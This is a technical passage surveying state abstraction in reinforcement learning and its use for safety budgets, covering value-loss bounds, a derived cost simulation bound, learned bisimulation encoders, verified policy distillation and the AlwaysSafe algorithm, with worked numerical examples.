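Abel and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2016, asked how much return an agent loses if it plans in the merged model and then acts in the original task. Their first condition relaxes Q\*-irrelevance. It merges two states only if their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from any state is then at most

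2ε / (1−γ)²

Their proof has three steps:

1. Averaging values over a block introduces an error of up to ε. Each further step of planning in the merged model adds another such error, discounted by γ, so the merged model's values are within ε/(1−γ) of the true ones.
2. The merged model may overrate one action by that amount and underrate another by the same amount. The action it ranks highest is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ) worse than the true best action.
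3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ).

The second condition relaxes bisimulation. It merges states if their rewards differ by at most ε and their probabilities of reaching each block also differ by at most ε. Abel and colleagues show that such states have optimal values within ε[1 + γ(|S|−1)]/(1−γ) of each other, where |S| is the number of states. Substituting this for ε in the first result bounds the loss by

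2ε[1 + γ(|S|−1)] / (1−γ)³

The bound depends on the number of states because the probability of each block may be off by ε, and these errors add up across blocks. The other two conditions compare the relative sizes of the action values in each state, either directly or after exponentiating them. Their bounds also assume that the totals used for scaling are close.

No policy can lose more than the largest possible return, 1/(1−γ), so a bound above that is uninformative. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, so the largest possible return is 20 and the first bound is informative only for ε below 0.025. For their random task with 100 states, the second bound would be informative only for ε below about 0.000013.

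The experiments used the first condition, solving each task in advance and then merging states greedily. Merging often did much less harm than the bound allows. In Minefield, a grid where stepping on a mine forfeits a small reward, the agent's behaviour stayed very nearly optimal as ε increased from 0. The settings listed for that task include ε = 0.5, where the bound allows a loss of 400. In a taxi task, the return began to fall steeply once ε passed 0.025. Abel and colleagues explain that the taxi earns a reward only by completing its job, so it gets nothing once merging removes information it needs to do so.

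### A bound for cost

A safety budget needs a different guarantee from the bounds above, which limit the reward lost relative to an optimal policy. The budget limits the cost-return of one particular policy, which may not be optimal for any objective. The metric also has to use costs instead of rewards, because with rewards the broken glass at left 2 is at distance 0 from the clean floor at right 2. With costs, the distance is 1.

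The bound below is a new derivation that applies the standard simulation argument to cost. That argument underlies the simulation lemma, which limits the error in a policy's value when the model of the task is slightly wrong. Here the abstract model plays the part of the inaccurate model. Let c̄(x, a) and P̄(x′ | x, a) be its costs and transition probabilities, obtained by averaging over each block. Assume that

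- any two merged states differ in cost by at most ε_c, for every action;
- their probabilities of reaching the blocks differ by at most ε_p in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all blocks;
- every cost lies between 0 and C_max.

An average over a block is then within the same limits of every state in it. Let V^c(s) be the cost-return of the lifted policy from state s, and V̄^c(x) the cost-return of the same policy in the abstract model. Write D for the largest difference between V^c(s) and V̄^c(φ(s)) over all states. For each action that the policy may take in s, this difference has three parts:

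- The immediate costs differ by at most ε_c.
- From the next state onwards, the two cost-returns differ by at most D. Discounting makes this γD.
- The abstract model may give the wrong probabilities for the next block. This contributes γ Σ_C [P(C | s, a) − P̄(C | φ(s), a)] V̄^c(C).

In the third part, V̄^c lies between 0 and C_max/(1−γ). The differences in probability add up to zero, so at most ε_p/2 of the probability goes to the wrong blocks, and each unit of it changes the cost-return by at most C_max/(1−γ). Altogether,

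D ≤ ε_c + γD + γ ε_p C_max / (2(1−γ))

and solving for D gives

D ≤ [ε_c + γ ε_p C_max / (2(1−γ))] / (1−γ)

The same bound applies to Q^c(s, a), because fixing the first action leaves the three parts unchanged. Tao and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for the rewards of one policy in two MDPs with the same states, which helps check the constants. The argument holds however the abstract model was obtained, so the model can be the source task itself, with ε_c and ε_p measured between each target state s and its source state φ(s).

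Let γ = 0.99, C_max = 1 and ε_c = ε_p = 0.001. The transition term is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.0495. Adding ε_c gives 0.0505, and dividing by 0.01 gives 5.05. The cost error contributes only 0.1 of this, and the transition error contributes the rest. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison for rewards and finds that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and is much larger than that of reward errors.

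### Tightening the budget

An error of 5.05 exceeds the budget of 5 that Yang and colleagues set in one of their navigation tasks. If a policy just meets a budget of 5 in the source task, the bound guarantees only that its cost-return in the target task is at most 10.05.

The usual remedy is to train the source policy with a stricter budget. If its cost-return is at most d − D in the source, it is at most d in the target. The table applies this to a budget of 5, with γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1.

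| ε_c and ε_p | Largest error D | Source budget, 5 − D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.505 | 4.495 |
| 0.0005 | 2.525 | 2.475 |
| 0.001 | 5.05 | −0.05 |

No policy qualifies in the last row, because costs are never negative and even a robot that never touched a hazard in the laboratory would exceed a budget of −0.05. If the original budget were 8 or 25, the same error would leave a budget of 2.95 or 19.95.

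A positive source budget can also be impossible to meet. In the toy case with the short and long routes, no policy can meet a budget below 1.82 from every state, because the cost-return from inside the hazard is 1.82. In general, tightening the budget works only if d − D is at least the lowest cost-return any source policy can achieve.

### How loose the bound is

The figure of 5.05 assumes an extreme case. With an ε_p of 0.001, at most one step in 2,000 leads to the wrong block. The bound treats each of those steps as a move from a place where the robot never incurs another cost to one where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever, a difference of 100. Real hazards are rarely like that, because the robot can usually leave them.

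The source task can provide a tighter figure than C_max/(1−γ). The derivation needs only the gap between the policy's highest and lowest cost-returns in the abstract model, and C_max/(1−γ) is the largest value this gap could have. If the policy's cost-returns in the laboratory all lie between 0 and 2, replacing 100 with 2 reduces the error from 5.05 to about 0.2 and raises the source budget from −0.05 to 4.8.

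*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) tightens the simulation lemma. It shows that existing bounds are quite loose, and become vacuous for large discount factors, because they handle compounding probability errors badly. Treating those errors separately gives a bound that is tight, including its constants, and grows sublinearly with the transition error.

The same idea applies to cost. Run the target task and the abstract model side by side from matching states. At each step they move to different blocks with probability at most ε_p/2, so they still match after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε_p/2)^t. While they match, their costs differ by at most ε_c, and after they separate, by at most C_max. Adding up the discounted differences gives

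D ≤ [ε_c + γ ε_p C_max / (2(1−γ))] / [1 − γ + γ ε_p/2]

The two formulas differ only in the denominator. With the earlier numbers, the error falls from 5.05 to 4.81, which leaves a source budget of 0.19. The improvement is much larger when the transitions match poorly. With ε_p = 0.1, the first formula gives 495 and the second gives 83. No cost-return can exceed 100.

A worst-case bound is unnecessary when both tasks are known and have the same transitions. *ModelDiff* (Liu, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) shows that if two tasks differ only in their rewards, the change in a policy's return equals its return on the difference between the rewards. The same holds for costs. Suppose the laboratory copy of the warehouse has no broken glass, and the source policy takes the left aisle with probability p. The difference in cost is 1 at left 2 and 0 elsewhere, so the glass adds exactly 0.81p to the cost-return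 from the start. The general bound, with ε_c = 1, ε_p = 0 and γ = 0.9, allows an error of 10.

These calculations all require the target's costs or transition probabilities, which take data to estimate. Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy in their distances. For two tasks with 20 states each, γ = 0.99 and rewards that differ by at most 1, the formula requires about 72 billion samples of every action in every state to bring the error below 1 with 95% probability. This is also a worst-case figure, but collecting some of those samples in the target task would mean driving the robot into a hazard. Lidar also has too many possible readings to list and compare in pairs. Later methods train neural networks to learn the abstraction from a limited set of experiences.

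## Learned abstractions, from 2019: what neural representations keep and discard

Camera images are even harder to list and compare than lidar readings. One frame of an Atari video game contains 33,600 numbers, though a player of Pong needs only the positions and velocities of three objects. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues used this example in *DeepMDP* (2019) to argue for learning the abstraction from experience. A neural network called the encoder turns each input into a short list of numbers, its representation. The encoder is a state abstraction φ. It merges two inputs completely if their representations are equal. If the representations are only close, it merges the inputs partly, because a policy that varies smoothly with the representation will treat them almost alike.

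Earlier encoders learned to reconstruct the image from its representation, so in a driving task they had to store clouds and buildings in as much detail as other cars. The methods below instead use bisimulation, or something close to it, to determine what the representation stores.

### Predicting rewards and the next representation

A DeepMDP is a model of the task that runs on representations. From a representation and an action it predicts the reward r̄ and the distribution P̄ of the next representation. Training reduces two losses:

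L_r(s, a) = |r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P(s, a) = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

Here φP(· | s, a) is the distribution that results from taking a real step and encoding the outcome, and W is the Wasserstein distance. The losses measure how far the encoder and model are from meeting the two conditions of bisimulation. If L_r and L_P now stand for the largest losses over all states and actions, Gelada and colleagues prove that

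|Q^π(s, a) − Q̄^π(φ(s), a)| ≤ (L_r + γ K L_P) / (1−γ)

for a policy π that acts on representations, where Q̄^π is its return in the model. The constant K limits how much the policy's value in the model can change per unit of distance between representations.

This formula generalizes the earlier simulation bound. If all distinct representations are at distance 1 from each other, W is the total variation distance. With costs in place of rewards, K is then at most C_max/(1−γ), which gives the earlier bound on cost-returns. A DeepMDP trained to predict costs would therefore have a guarantee about safety. But hazards tend to have sharp edges, so two positions a millimetre apart can have costs of 0 and 1, and K is then large unless the encoder places them well apart.

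Nobody can compute the largest loss over all possible images, so training uses the average loss over the states the robot visits. The guarantee therefore covers only the average error over those states. Suppose the robot spends one step in 1,000 in a hazard, where the model predicts a cost of 0 instead of 1, and the model is otherwise perfect. The average loss is 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the average error in the cost-return is at most 0.1, but the error inside the hazard is at least 1.

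A bad abstraction can also have low loss on the training data. *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features* (2021) gives an example in which the encoder keeps only the remainder when a state's number is divided by three. This representation perfectly preserves the rewards and its own transitions on the data, but a policy that learns to imitate the best policy from these representations does much worse in the real task.

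### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained the distances between representations directly. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), draws random pairs of past steps i and j and adjusts the encoder to reduce

J(φ) = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂(· | z_i, a_i), P̂(· | z_j, a_j)) )²

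The representations are z_i and z_j, and ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. P̂ is a learned model that predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next representation. The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ between Gaussians has a simple formula, so it can be computed without solving a transport problem. Suppose two steps have rewards of 1 and 0, the predicted next representations are 2 apart with equal spread, and γ = 0.9. The target distance is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the representations are currently 3 apart, the loss is (3 − 2.8)² = 0.04, and updating the encoder moves them slightly closer together. Training alternates between the encoder, the model and the policy.

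The main experiments used camera images of simulated robots in nine tasks with three kinds of background: plain, coloured circles drifting like gas particles, and natural video. Zhang and colleagues ran ten random seeds per setting and reported the results as learning curves. SLAC, a method with a reconstruction loss, generally did best on plain backgrounds. With the circles, the other methods began to decline while DBC stayed level, and with natural video DBC did substantially better than the rest. An encoder trained with circles also transferred to video backgrounds that were absent from its training.

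They then tested driving on a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles. Five cameras gave the car a 300-degree view. The table shows averages over 100 episodes for DBC, DeepMDP and SAC, a standard algorithm that here learned directly from the images.

| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (m) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
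| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove farthest, but its crash intensity was 37% higher than DeepMDP's. If that figure is a total per episode, DBC's crash intensity per metre was lower (14.9 against 18.4), but a safety budget limits the total. The reward function, which helps explain the result, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.0001 for each newton-second of collision impulse. If crash intensity is in the same unit, the direct penalty for DBC's 2,673 is only 0.27, equal to the reward for driving 27 centimetres, although crashing also reduces the car's future progress.

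It is less certain that the bisimulation loss itself produced these gains. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of such methods measured mainly final returns, so it is unclear how accurate the learned distances are and what caused any improvement. They compared five recent methods and added a test in which only the distance loss trains the encoder.

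### Features that several environments share

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) finds the relevant part of an observation by comparing environments. In a block MDP, a smaller hidden state generates the robot's rich observations, and each observation can come from only one hidden state. The environments share the hidden task but differ in irrelevant details. For example, the lamps might be brighter near the exit in one warehouse but not in another. Brightness then predicts the reward only in the first warehouse, while distance to the exit predicts it in both.

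When the variables are already separate and their relations are linear, the method works backwards from the reward:

1. Find the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment.
2. For each of these variables, find the earlier variables that predict it in the same way everywhere.
3. Repeat until no new variables appear.

The result is the set of the reward's causal ancestors, the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. Keeping only these gives a model-irrelevance abstraction, provided that the environments differ enough to rule out the others. For images, the method trains an encoder with a shared dynamics model. It also trains a classifier to identify an image's environment from its representation, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail.

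The same search could start from the cost instead of the reward. For the laboratory robot, it would find the hazard readings. But like Walsh and colleagues' GATA algorithm, it couldn't find a cause that operates only in the target task, such as the distance to the goal in the warehouse with the forklift.

### A hazard that the reward ignores

Zhang and colleagues connect DBC to the same idea. They show that a bisimulation partition corresponds to the causal ancestors of the reward, and that the representation also works for new rewards with the same ancestors or a subset of them. An encoder trained on walking should therefore also work for running, and in their tests it did. They expect it to fail at picking up objects, because the encoder ignores objects, which don't affect the reward for walking.

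A hazard can be an object of this kind. Take the warehouse with two aisles, and suppose that broken glass lies in the left aisle in half of the runs and in the right aisle in the others. The camera shows the glass from the start, but it doesn't affect movement or reward. The two starting images are then bisimilar, and an encoder that reaches zero loss gives them the same representation. Any policy that uses the encoder goes left with the same probability p in both cases. Its average cost-return is

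0.81 × [½p + ½(1 − p)] = 0.405

whatever p is. With a budget of 0.25, no policy on these representations is safe, though a policy that could see the glass would have a cost-return of 0. Training the policy with a cost constraint doesn't help if the encoder stays fixed.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) criticizes bisimulation representations in general for capturing mainly what the reward depends on. They suit a known reward but are less suitable for training before the task is known.

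### Learning without a reward

Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained encoders without using rewards at all. They wanted the representation to be Markov, so that the history adds nothing to its predictions. They proved that two conditions are together sufficient:

- The representations before and after a step give as much information about the action taken as the full states do.
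- The ratio P(s′ | s) / P(s′) is the same for the representations as for the states. It compares how often s′ follows s with how often s′ occurs overall.

In practice, one network guesses the action from two consecutive representations, and another learns to tell consecutive pairs from shuffled ones.

An encoder that meets these conditions keeps the glass because the glass stays in place during a run. An image with glass on the left never follows one with glass on the right, so seeing glass on the left doubles the chance that the next image shows it there too. An encoder that dropped the glass would lose that factor of two in the ratio. A goal also stays in place for many steps, so the encoder keeps the goal readings for the same reason. The abstraction therefore protects against unknown hazards but does not remove the extra observations that prevent the old policy from running.

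Other reward-free methods focus on what the agent can control. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) replaces the reward in bisimulation with information about the effects of actions. Such a representation could still merge glass with clean floor, because the robot's actions have the same effects on both.

### Adding the cost, and the problem of rare costs

The direct repair is to put the cost into the target distance:

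d(s, s′) = |r − r′| + λ|c − c′| + γW

The weight λ sets how much a difference in cost counts toward d(s, s′). The cost-returns of two states differ by at most d(s, s′)/λ, by the same induction as for rewards. One can drop the reward term for transfer.

Adding the cost isn't enough if the distance averages over the current policy's actions, as it does in the metric that Zhang and colleagues analyse. Suppose the policy goes left or right with equal probability at the start. Wherever the glass is, the robot enters that aisle half of the time. The two starting images have the same average cost and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities, so their distance is 0 and the encoder merges them. The policy then can't learn to choose the clean aisle, and its cost-return stays at 0.405. The original metric avoids this problem by comparing each action separately. Going left leads to glass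 in one case and clean floor in the other, so the distance is 0.81λ.

Training the encoder through an estimate of Q^c for each action would also separate the images. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses a related design without a bisimulation distance. Its model learns to predict both rewards and safety violations from images, and a separate estimate of future cost helps train the policy. The paper reports competitive results for reward and for meeting the constraints.

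Rare costs can also make an encoder discard too much. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that if the reward is always zero, an encoder can reach zero bisimulation loss by giving every input the same representation. The same argument applies to a distance based only on cost. If the data come from a policy that already avoids every hazard, all costs are zero and the encoder need not distinguish between inputs.

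A few violations make little difference to this. If one step in 1,000 has a cost of 1, about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one such step, and about a quarter of 128-pair batches include such a pair. With λ = 1, an encoder that maps everything to a single point has an average loss of 0.002. One remedy is to visit hazards deliberately in the laboratory, where this does no harm, and to sample those steps more often, but this doesn't work for hazards that exist only in the target.

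Research on learned bisimulation in 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed other problems. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) revises the distance and adjusts its weighting during training. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to a model that plans from images. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses sparse rewards by giving the agent an exploration bonus based on distances between representations. A similar bonus based on costs would send the robot towards unfamiliar hazards, so it would be suitable only in the laboratory. No bisimulation method with a separate cost term seems to have become established.

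*Deep SPI* (2025) gives a guarantee for updating a policy with a learned model, but "safe" in its title refers to improving the return. The guarantee requires the new policy to keep each action's probability below 1/γ times its old value. With γ = 0.99, an action the old policy took half the time could rise to a probability of at most about 0.505.

### Models that keep safety labels

A different approach is to build a model small enough to check by computer. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) starts with a trained policy and learns a finite model of its environment, along with a simpler policy that runs on the model's states. Each real state has labels, such as "unsafe", that a person defines in advance. The encoder writes each abstract state as a string of bits and copies the labels into reserved positions, so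 it can't merge an unsafe state with a safe one, however rarely the agent visits the unsafe state.

A program called a model checker can then compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the model. To apply the answer to the real environment, one needs a limit on the error. Let Q^U(s, a) be the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, in which an event at step t counts as γ^t, and let Q̄^U be the same quantity in the model. The bound is

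E|Q^U(s, a) − Q̄^U(φ(s), a)| ≤ γ L_P / (1−γ)

L_P is the total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of the next abstract state, averaged over the states and actions that the simplified policy visits in the long run.

The argument is the same as for the earlier bound on cost-returns, with two differences. The labels match exactly, so only transition errors matter, and a wrong transition changes the probability of a later accident by at most 1. The argument works for average errors because the frequency of visits to each state is stable, so the error at the next state has the same long-run average as the error at the current one.

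The settled pattern is an assumption (ergodicity) that holds for tasks that restart after each episode. To estimate L_P, one runs the simplified policy in the real environment and averages 1 − P̄(φ(s_{t+1}) | φ(s_t), a_t), where P̄ is the probability the model assigned to what happened. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the formula requires ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, or about 33,400 with the values Delgrange and colleagues used (ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005). The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which usually assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run aren't independent.

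The estimate is also too high when the environment is random. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so its estimated loss is 0.5, though its true loss is 0. The 2021 experiments used small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and most estimated losses were between 0.2 and 0.6.

The follow-up, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), put the losses directly into the training objective and obtained simplified policies up to ten times faster. It also reports failure values computed with γ = 0.99. The last column below shows the 2021 bound applied to its results.

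| Task | Abstract states | Transition loss | Failure value in the model | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the bound gives no information in any of the five tasks. Running the model and the environment side by side, as in the tighter simulation bound, would give a bound of 0.93 for LunarLander if the loss held in every state and not only on average, which is still compatible with almost any failure rate. The models' actual errors may be much smaller than these bounds. In the same experiments, the return from the start differed between model and environment by at most 4.3, where returns can range from −50 to 50.

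To limit the average error to 0.05, the transition loss would have to be about 0.0005, which is 260 times smaller than the best value in the table. Estimating the loss that precisely would take about 13 million steps in the real environment.

The guarantee is weakest for states the policy rarely visits. If the encoder merges two states, their failure values differ by at most the same bound multiplied by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in s. If each state accounts for one step in 1,000, the multiplier is 2,000. A good policy spends little time near hazards, so the multiplier is usually large there.

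### One-sided abstractions in control verification

Engineers who verify controllers often use simulation relations, which are weaker than bisimulation. Milner introduced them for computer programs in 1971. An abstract model simulates a real system if it can match every step that the real system can take. The model may also contain behaviour that never occurs in reality. If no run of the model reaches a hazard, no run of the real system does either. When a controller chooses the actions, the model has to include every possible outcome of each chosen action.

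*Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) allowed a system and its model to stay within a fixed distance of each other instead of matching exactly. An engineer can then enlarge each hazard by that distance and check the model against the larger hazards.

The same reasoning works for a cost budget. Give each block x a number U(x) ≥ 0 such that, for every state s in the block,

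U(x) ≥ Σ_a π(a | x) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ_C P(C | s, a) U(C) ]

The policy's cost-return from s is at most U(φ(s)), by induction on the number of steps. The states in a block may have different costs and transitions, as long as U is large enough for the worst of them.

Suppose the glass is always in the left aisle, and the abstraction merges the two aisles. The worst cost in the second half of an aisle is 1, so U is 1 there, 0.9 in the first half and 0.81 at the start. With a budget of 0.5, the check rejects both routes, including the one without glass. The averaged model gave both routes a cost-return of 0.405, so it accepted both, including the one through the glass. A one-sided abstraction can reject safe policies, but it never approves one that exceeds the budget.

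The inequality has to hold in every state, and samples alone can't establish that. Verification engineers usually derive the inequality from equations of motion and limits on disturbances, then divide the state space into a grid. A grid that divided each of the laboratory robot's 32 lidar readings into ten intervals would have 10³² cells.

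## Abstractions defined by cost, 2021: the AlwaysSafe algorithm

Many safety rules depend on far fewer variables than the 32 lidar readings that make such a grid so large. For example, whether a robot's motor overheats depends on the motor and its load, and usually not on where the robot is going. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) assumed in *AlwaysSafe* that an expert can write down a small model of the rule, with the variables involved, how they change, and the cost of each action. Their algorithm learns the rest of the task in the real environment while keeping every policy it runs within the safety budget.

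Simão and colleagues use a small model to keep a policy safe when that policy takes the full state as input. Earlier researchers working on abstraction had mostly computed a policy in the small model and then run it in the full task.

### Bisimulation with cost in place of reward

An abstraction φ is cost-model-irrelevant if any two states s₁ and s₂ that it merges meet two conditions for every action a and every block C:

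c(s₁, a) = c(s₂, a)

P(C | s₁, a) = P(C | s₂, a)

These are the conditions of bisimulation, or model-irrelevance, with the cost in place of the reward. Merged states can therefore have different rewards and different best actions.

Partition refinement also works, provided it starts by grouping states by cost. Take the warehouse with broken glass in the second half of the left aisle:

1. Only left 2 has a cost, so the first two blocks are {left 2} and {start, left 1, right 1, right 2, exit}.
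2. Left 1 leads to left 2 and the other states in its block don't, so left 1 separates.
3. The action "left" leads from the start to left 1, so the start separates.
4. Right 1, right 2 and the exit lead only to one another, so nothing else splits.

Grouping by reward also gave four blocks, but it merged the glass with the clean floor. Grouping by cost separates those two, but it merges the right aisle with the exit because no cost can follow from either. The resulting abstraction therefore no longer shows where the reward is.

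If a policy chooses actions the same way in states that are merged together, the abstract model gives its exact cost-return. The proof is the earlier induction on the number of steps left, with c in place of r. The result again does not depend on the weights used to average each block.

### Finding the variables that influence the cost

Partition refinement, as carried out above, requires a list of all the states. A factored CMDP avoids the list by describing each state with a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ. The next value of each variable depends on the action and on a few current variables, its parents:

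P(s′ | s, a) = Π_i P(s′_i | values of X_i's parents in s, a)

The cost is a sum of terms that each depend on a few variables. The construction of the abstraction starts with the variables that appear in the cost, adds their parents under each action, then adds the parents of those, and continues until nothing new appears. The function φ keeps the resulting set, the cost's ancestors, and discards all other variables.

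Suppose a delivery robot can drive or wait, and carries the same parcel for a whole run. Each step with an overheated motor has a cost of 1.

| Variable | Values | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature | Normal, overheated | Current |
| Motor current | Low, high | Parcel weight |
| Parcel weight | Light, heavy | Parcel weight |
| Position | 25 cells | Position |
| Destination | 25 cells | Destination |

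Driving with a heavy parcel makes the current high at the next step, and driving with a high current makes the motor overheat one step later. The construction starts with the temperature, then adds the current and then the weight. It discards the position and the destination, which reduces 5,000 states to 8.

The parcel's weight affects the cost, but the effect takes two steps to appear. For example, two robots start with a normal temperature and a low current, one with a heavy parcel and one with a light parcel, and both drive. At the second step, both motors are still at a normal temperature, but the current is high in the robot with the heavy parcel. At the third step, that robot has a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 0. An abstraction that kept only the temperature and the current would merge the two starting states, although the probability of a high current at the next step is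 1 with the heavy parcel and 0 with the light one.

Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, gives the full proof that keeping the ancestors always works. Merged states have the same costs because every variable in the cost is an ancestor. For the transitions, the probability of reaching a block is a sum over all values of the discarded variables. Their probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

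P(C | s, a) = Π_{i kept} P(C_i | values of X_i's parents in s, a)

where C_i is the value of variable i in block C. The parents of a kept variable are also kept, so merged states have the same values for them and the product is the same.

Influence in the other direction doesn't matter. If an overheated motor slowed the robot down, the temperature would become a parent of the position, but the construction would still discard the position.

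A small change to the task can make every variable an ancestor. Suppose the robot continues after a delivery and can put down the parcel only at the destination. The next weight then depends on the position and the destination, so φ has to keep all five variables. Position and destination now affect safety because a robot beside its destination can put down a heavy parcel at once, while one on the far side of the warehouse has to carry it until the motor overheats.

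The ancestor construction doesn't always give the smallest abstraction. If the weight had 100 possible values but only those above 20 kilograms raised the current, the construction would keep all 100 values, while partition refinement would reduce them to two groups.

Simão and colleagues also use a taxi that must not run out of fuel. The passenger's location and destination don't affect the fuel, so the abstraction discards them. It keeps the taxi's location and fuel level.

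### The linear programme

The algorithm needs a policy that collects as much reward as possible within the budget. For a task with known probabilities and a fixed number of steps H, this is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are occupancies. The occupancy y_t(s, a) is the probability that the robot is in state s at step t and takes action a. The programme maximises Σ y_t(s, a) r(s, a) under three constraints:

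- At step 1, the occupancies match the distribution of starting states.
- The probability of being in a state at step t equals the total probability of moving into it from step t − 1.
- The expected cost Σ y_t(s, a) c(s, a) is at most d.

The policy then takes action a in state s at step t with probability y_t(s, a) / Σ_{a′} y_t(s, a′). Rewards and costs are not discounted, and "safe" means safe when an episode starts in the usual way.

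A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), estimates them from experience and puts a confidence interval around each one. It then solves for the best combination of a policy and a set of probabilities within the intervals, using the highest plausible rewards and the lowest plausible costs. This optimism leads the agent to explore places it knows little about. But an optimistic estimate of the cost can be too low, so OptCMDP may exceed the budget while it learns.

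AlwaysSafe keeps the optimism about rewards and takes the costs from the expert's model. It adds an occupancy z_t(x, a) for each abstract state x, with these constraints:

z_t(x, a) = Σ_{s∈x} y_t(s, a)

Σ_a z_t(x′, a) = Σ_{x,a} P̄(x′ | x, a) z_{t−1}(x, a)

Σ z_t(x, a) c̄(x, a) ≤ d

The first constraint links the two levels. The second requires movement between blocks to follow the expert's probabilities P̄. This second constraint would be redundant if the full transition probabilities were known, because the real movement between blocks always satisfies it. During learning, it rules out optimistic guesses that contradict the safety model, such as the guess that driving with a heavy parcel leaves the current low. The third constraint is the budget.

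The solution gives two policies. The abstract policy uses the z values, so it is a lifted policy and acts the same way in states that are merged together. The detailed policy uses the y values and can act differently in each state.

### A worked example with six states

Simão and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-step task. The state has a position (0, 1 or 2) and a flag (0 or 1). At position 0, either action moves the robot to position 1, where the flag is 0 with probability p = 0.9 and 1 otherwise. At position 1, action a always has a cost of 1 but earns a reward of 1 only if the flag is 0. Action b has no cost and earns a reward of 1 only if the flag is 1. The budget is 0.1.

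The flag affects the reward but not the cost, so the abstraction discards it. The costs and returns in this table follow from the numbers above.

| Policy | Chance of a, flag 0 | Chance of a, flag 1 | Expected cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Best abstract policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Optimal policy | 0.111 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Optimistic, assuming p = 0.8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |

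The optimal policy never takes a when the flag is 1, since b gives more reward there and has no cost. It uses the whole cost budget in the other case, where it takes a with probability 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The abstract policy can't read the flag, so it takes a with probability 0.1 in both cases. Its cost is the same, but a tenth of that cost comes from taking a when the flag is 1, where b would give more reward.

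The last row shows how the detailed policy can become unsafe. Suppose the agent correctly estimates p = 0.9, with a margin of 0.1 on either side. The optimistic programme uses p = 0.8, because fewer visits to flag 0 leave more of the budget for each visit, and because flag 1 earns a reward at no cost. Its predicted return is 0.3 and its predicted cost is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. The actual cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which exceeds the budget.

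The constraints on z don't prevent this. They contain the correct cost of action a at position 1, but p doesn't appear in them because the abstraction discards the flag. If a policy treats merged states differently, its cost depends on how often each state occurs, which the agent has to learn from experience. The abstract policy from the same solution takes a with probability 0.1 and stays within the budget.

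### Testing the detailed policy and tightening its budget

Before running the detailed policy, AlwaysSafe can test it by computing its highest expected cost over all transition probabilities within the confidence intervals. This takes a second linear programme, with the policy fixed. If this cost is within the budget, the agent runs the detailed policy. Otherwise, it runs the abstract policy and collects more data.

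In the example, p could be as high as 1, so the optimistic policy could cost 0.125, and it fails the test. More data doesn't solve the problem, because with an estimate p̂ and a margin e, the highest cost is d(p̂ + e)/(p̂ − e), which is above d for every positive e. So the agent never switches to the detailed policy.

The remedy is to compute the detailed policy with a smaller budget βd but still test it against d. The factor β starts at 1. Each time the policy fails, the algorithm applies

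β ← β − α (highest cost − d) / d

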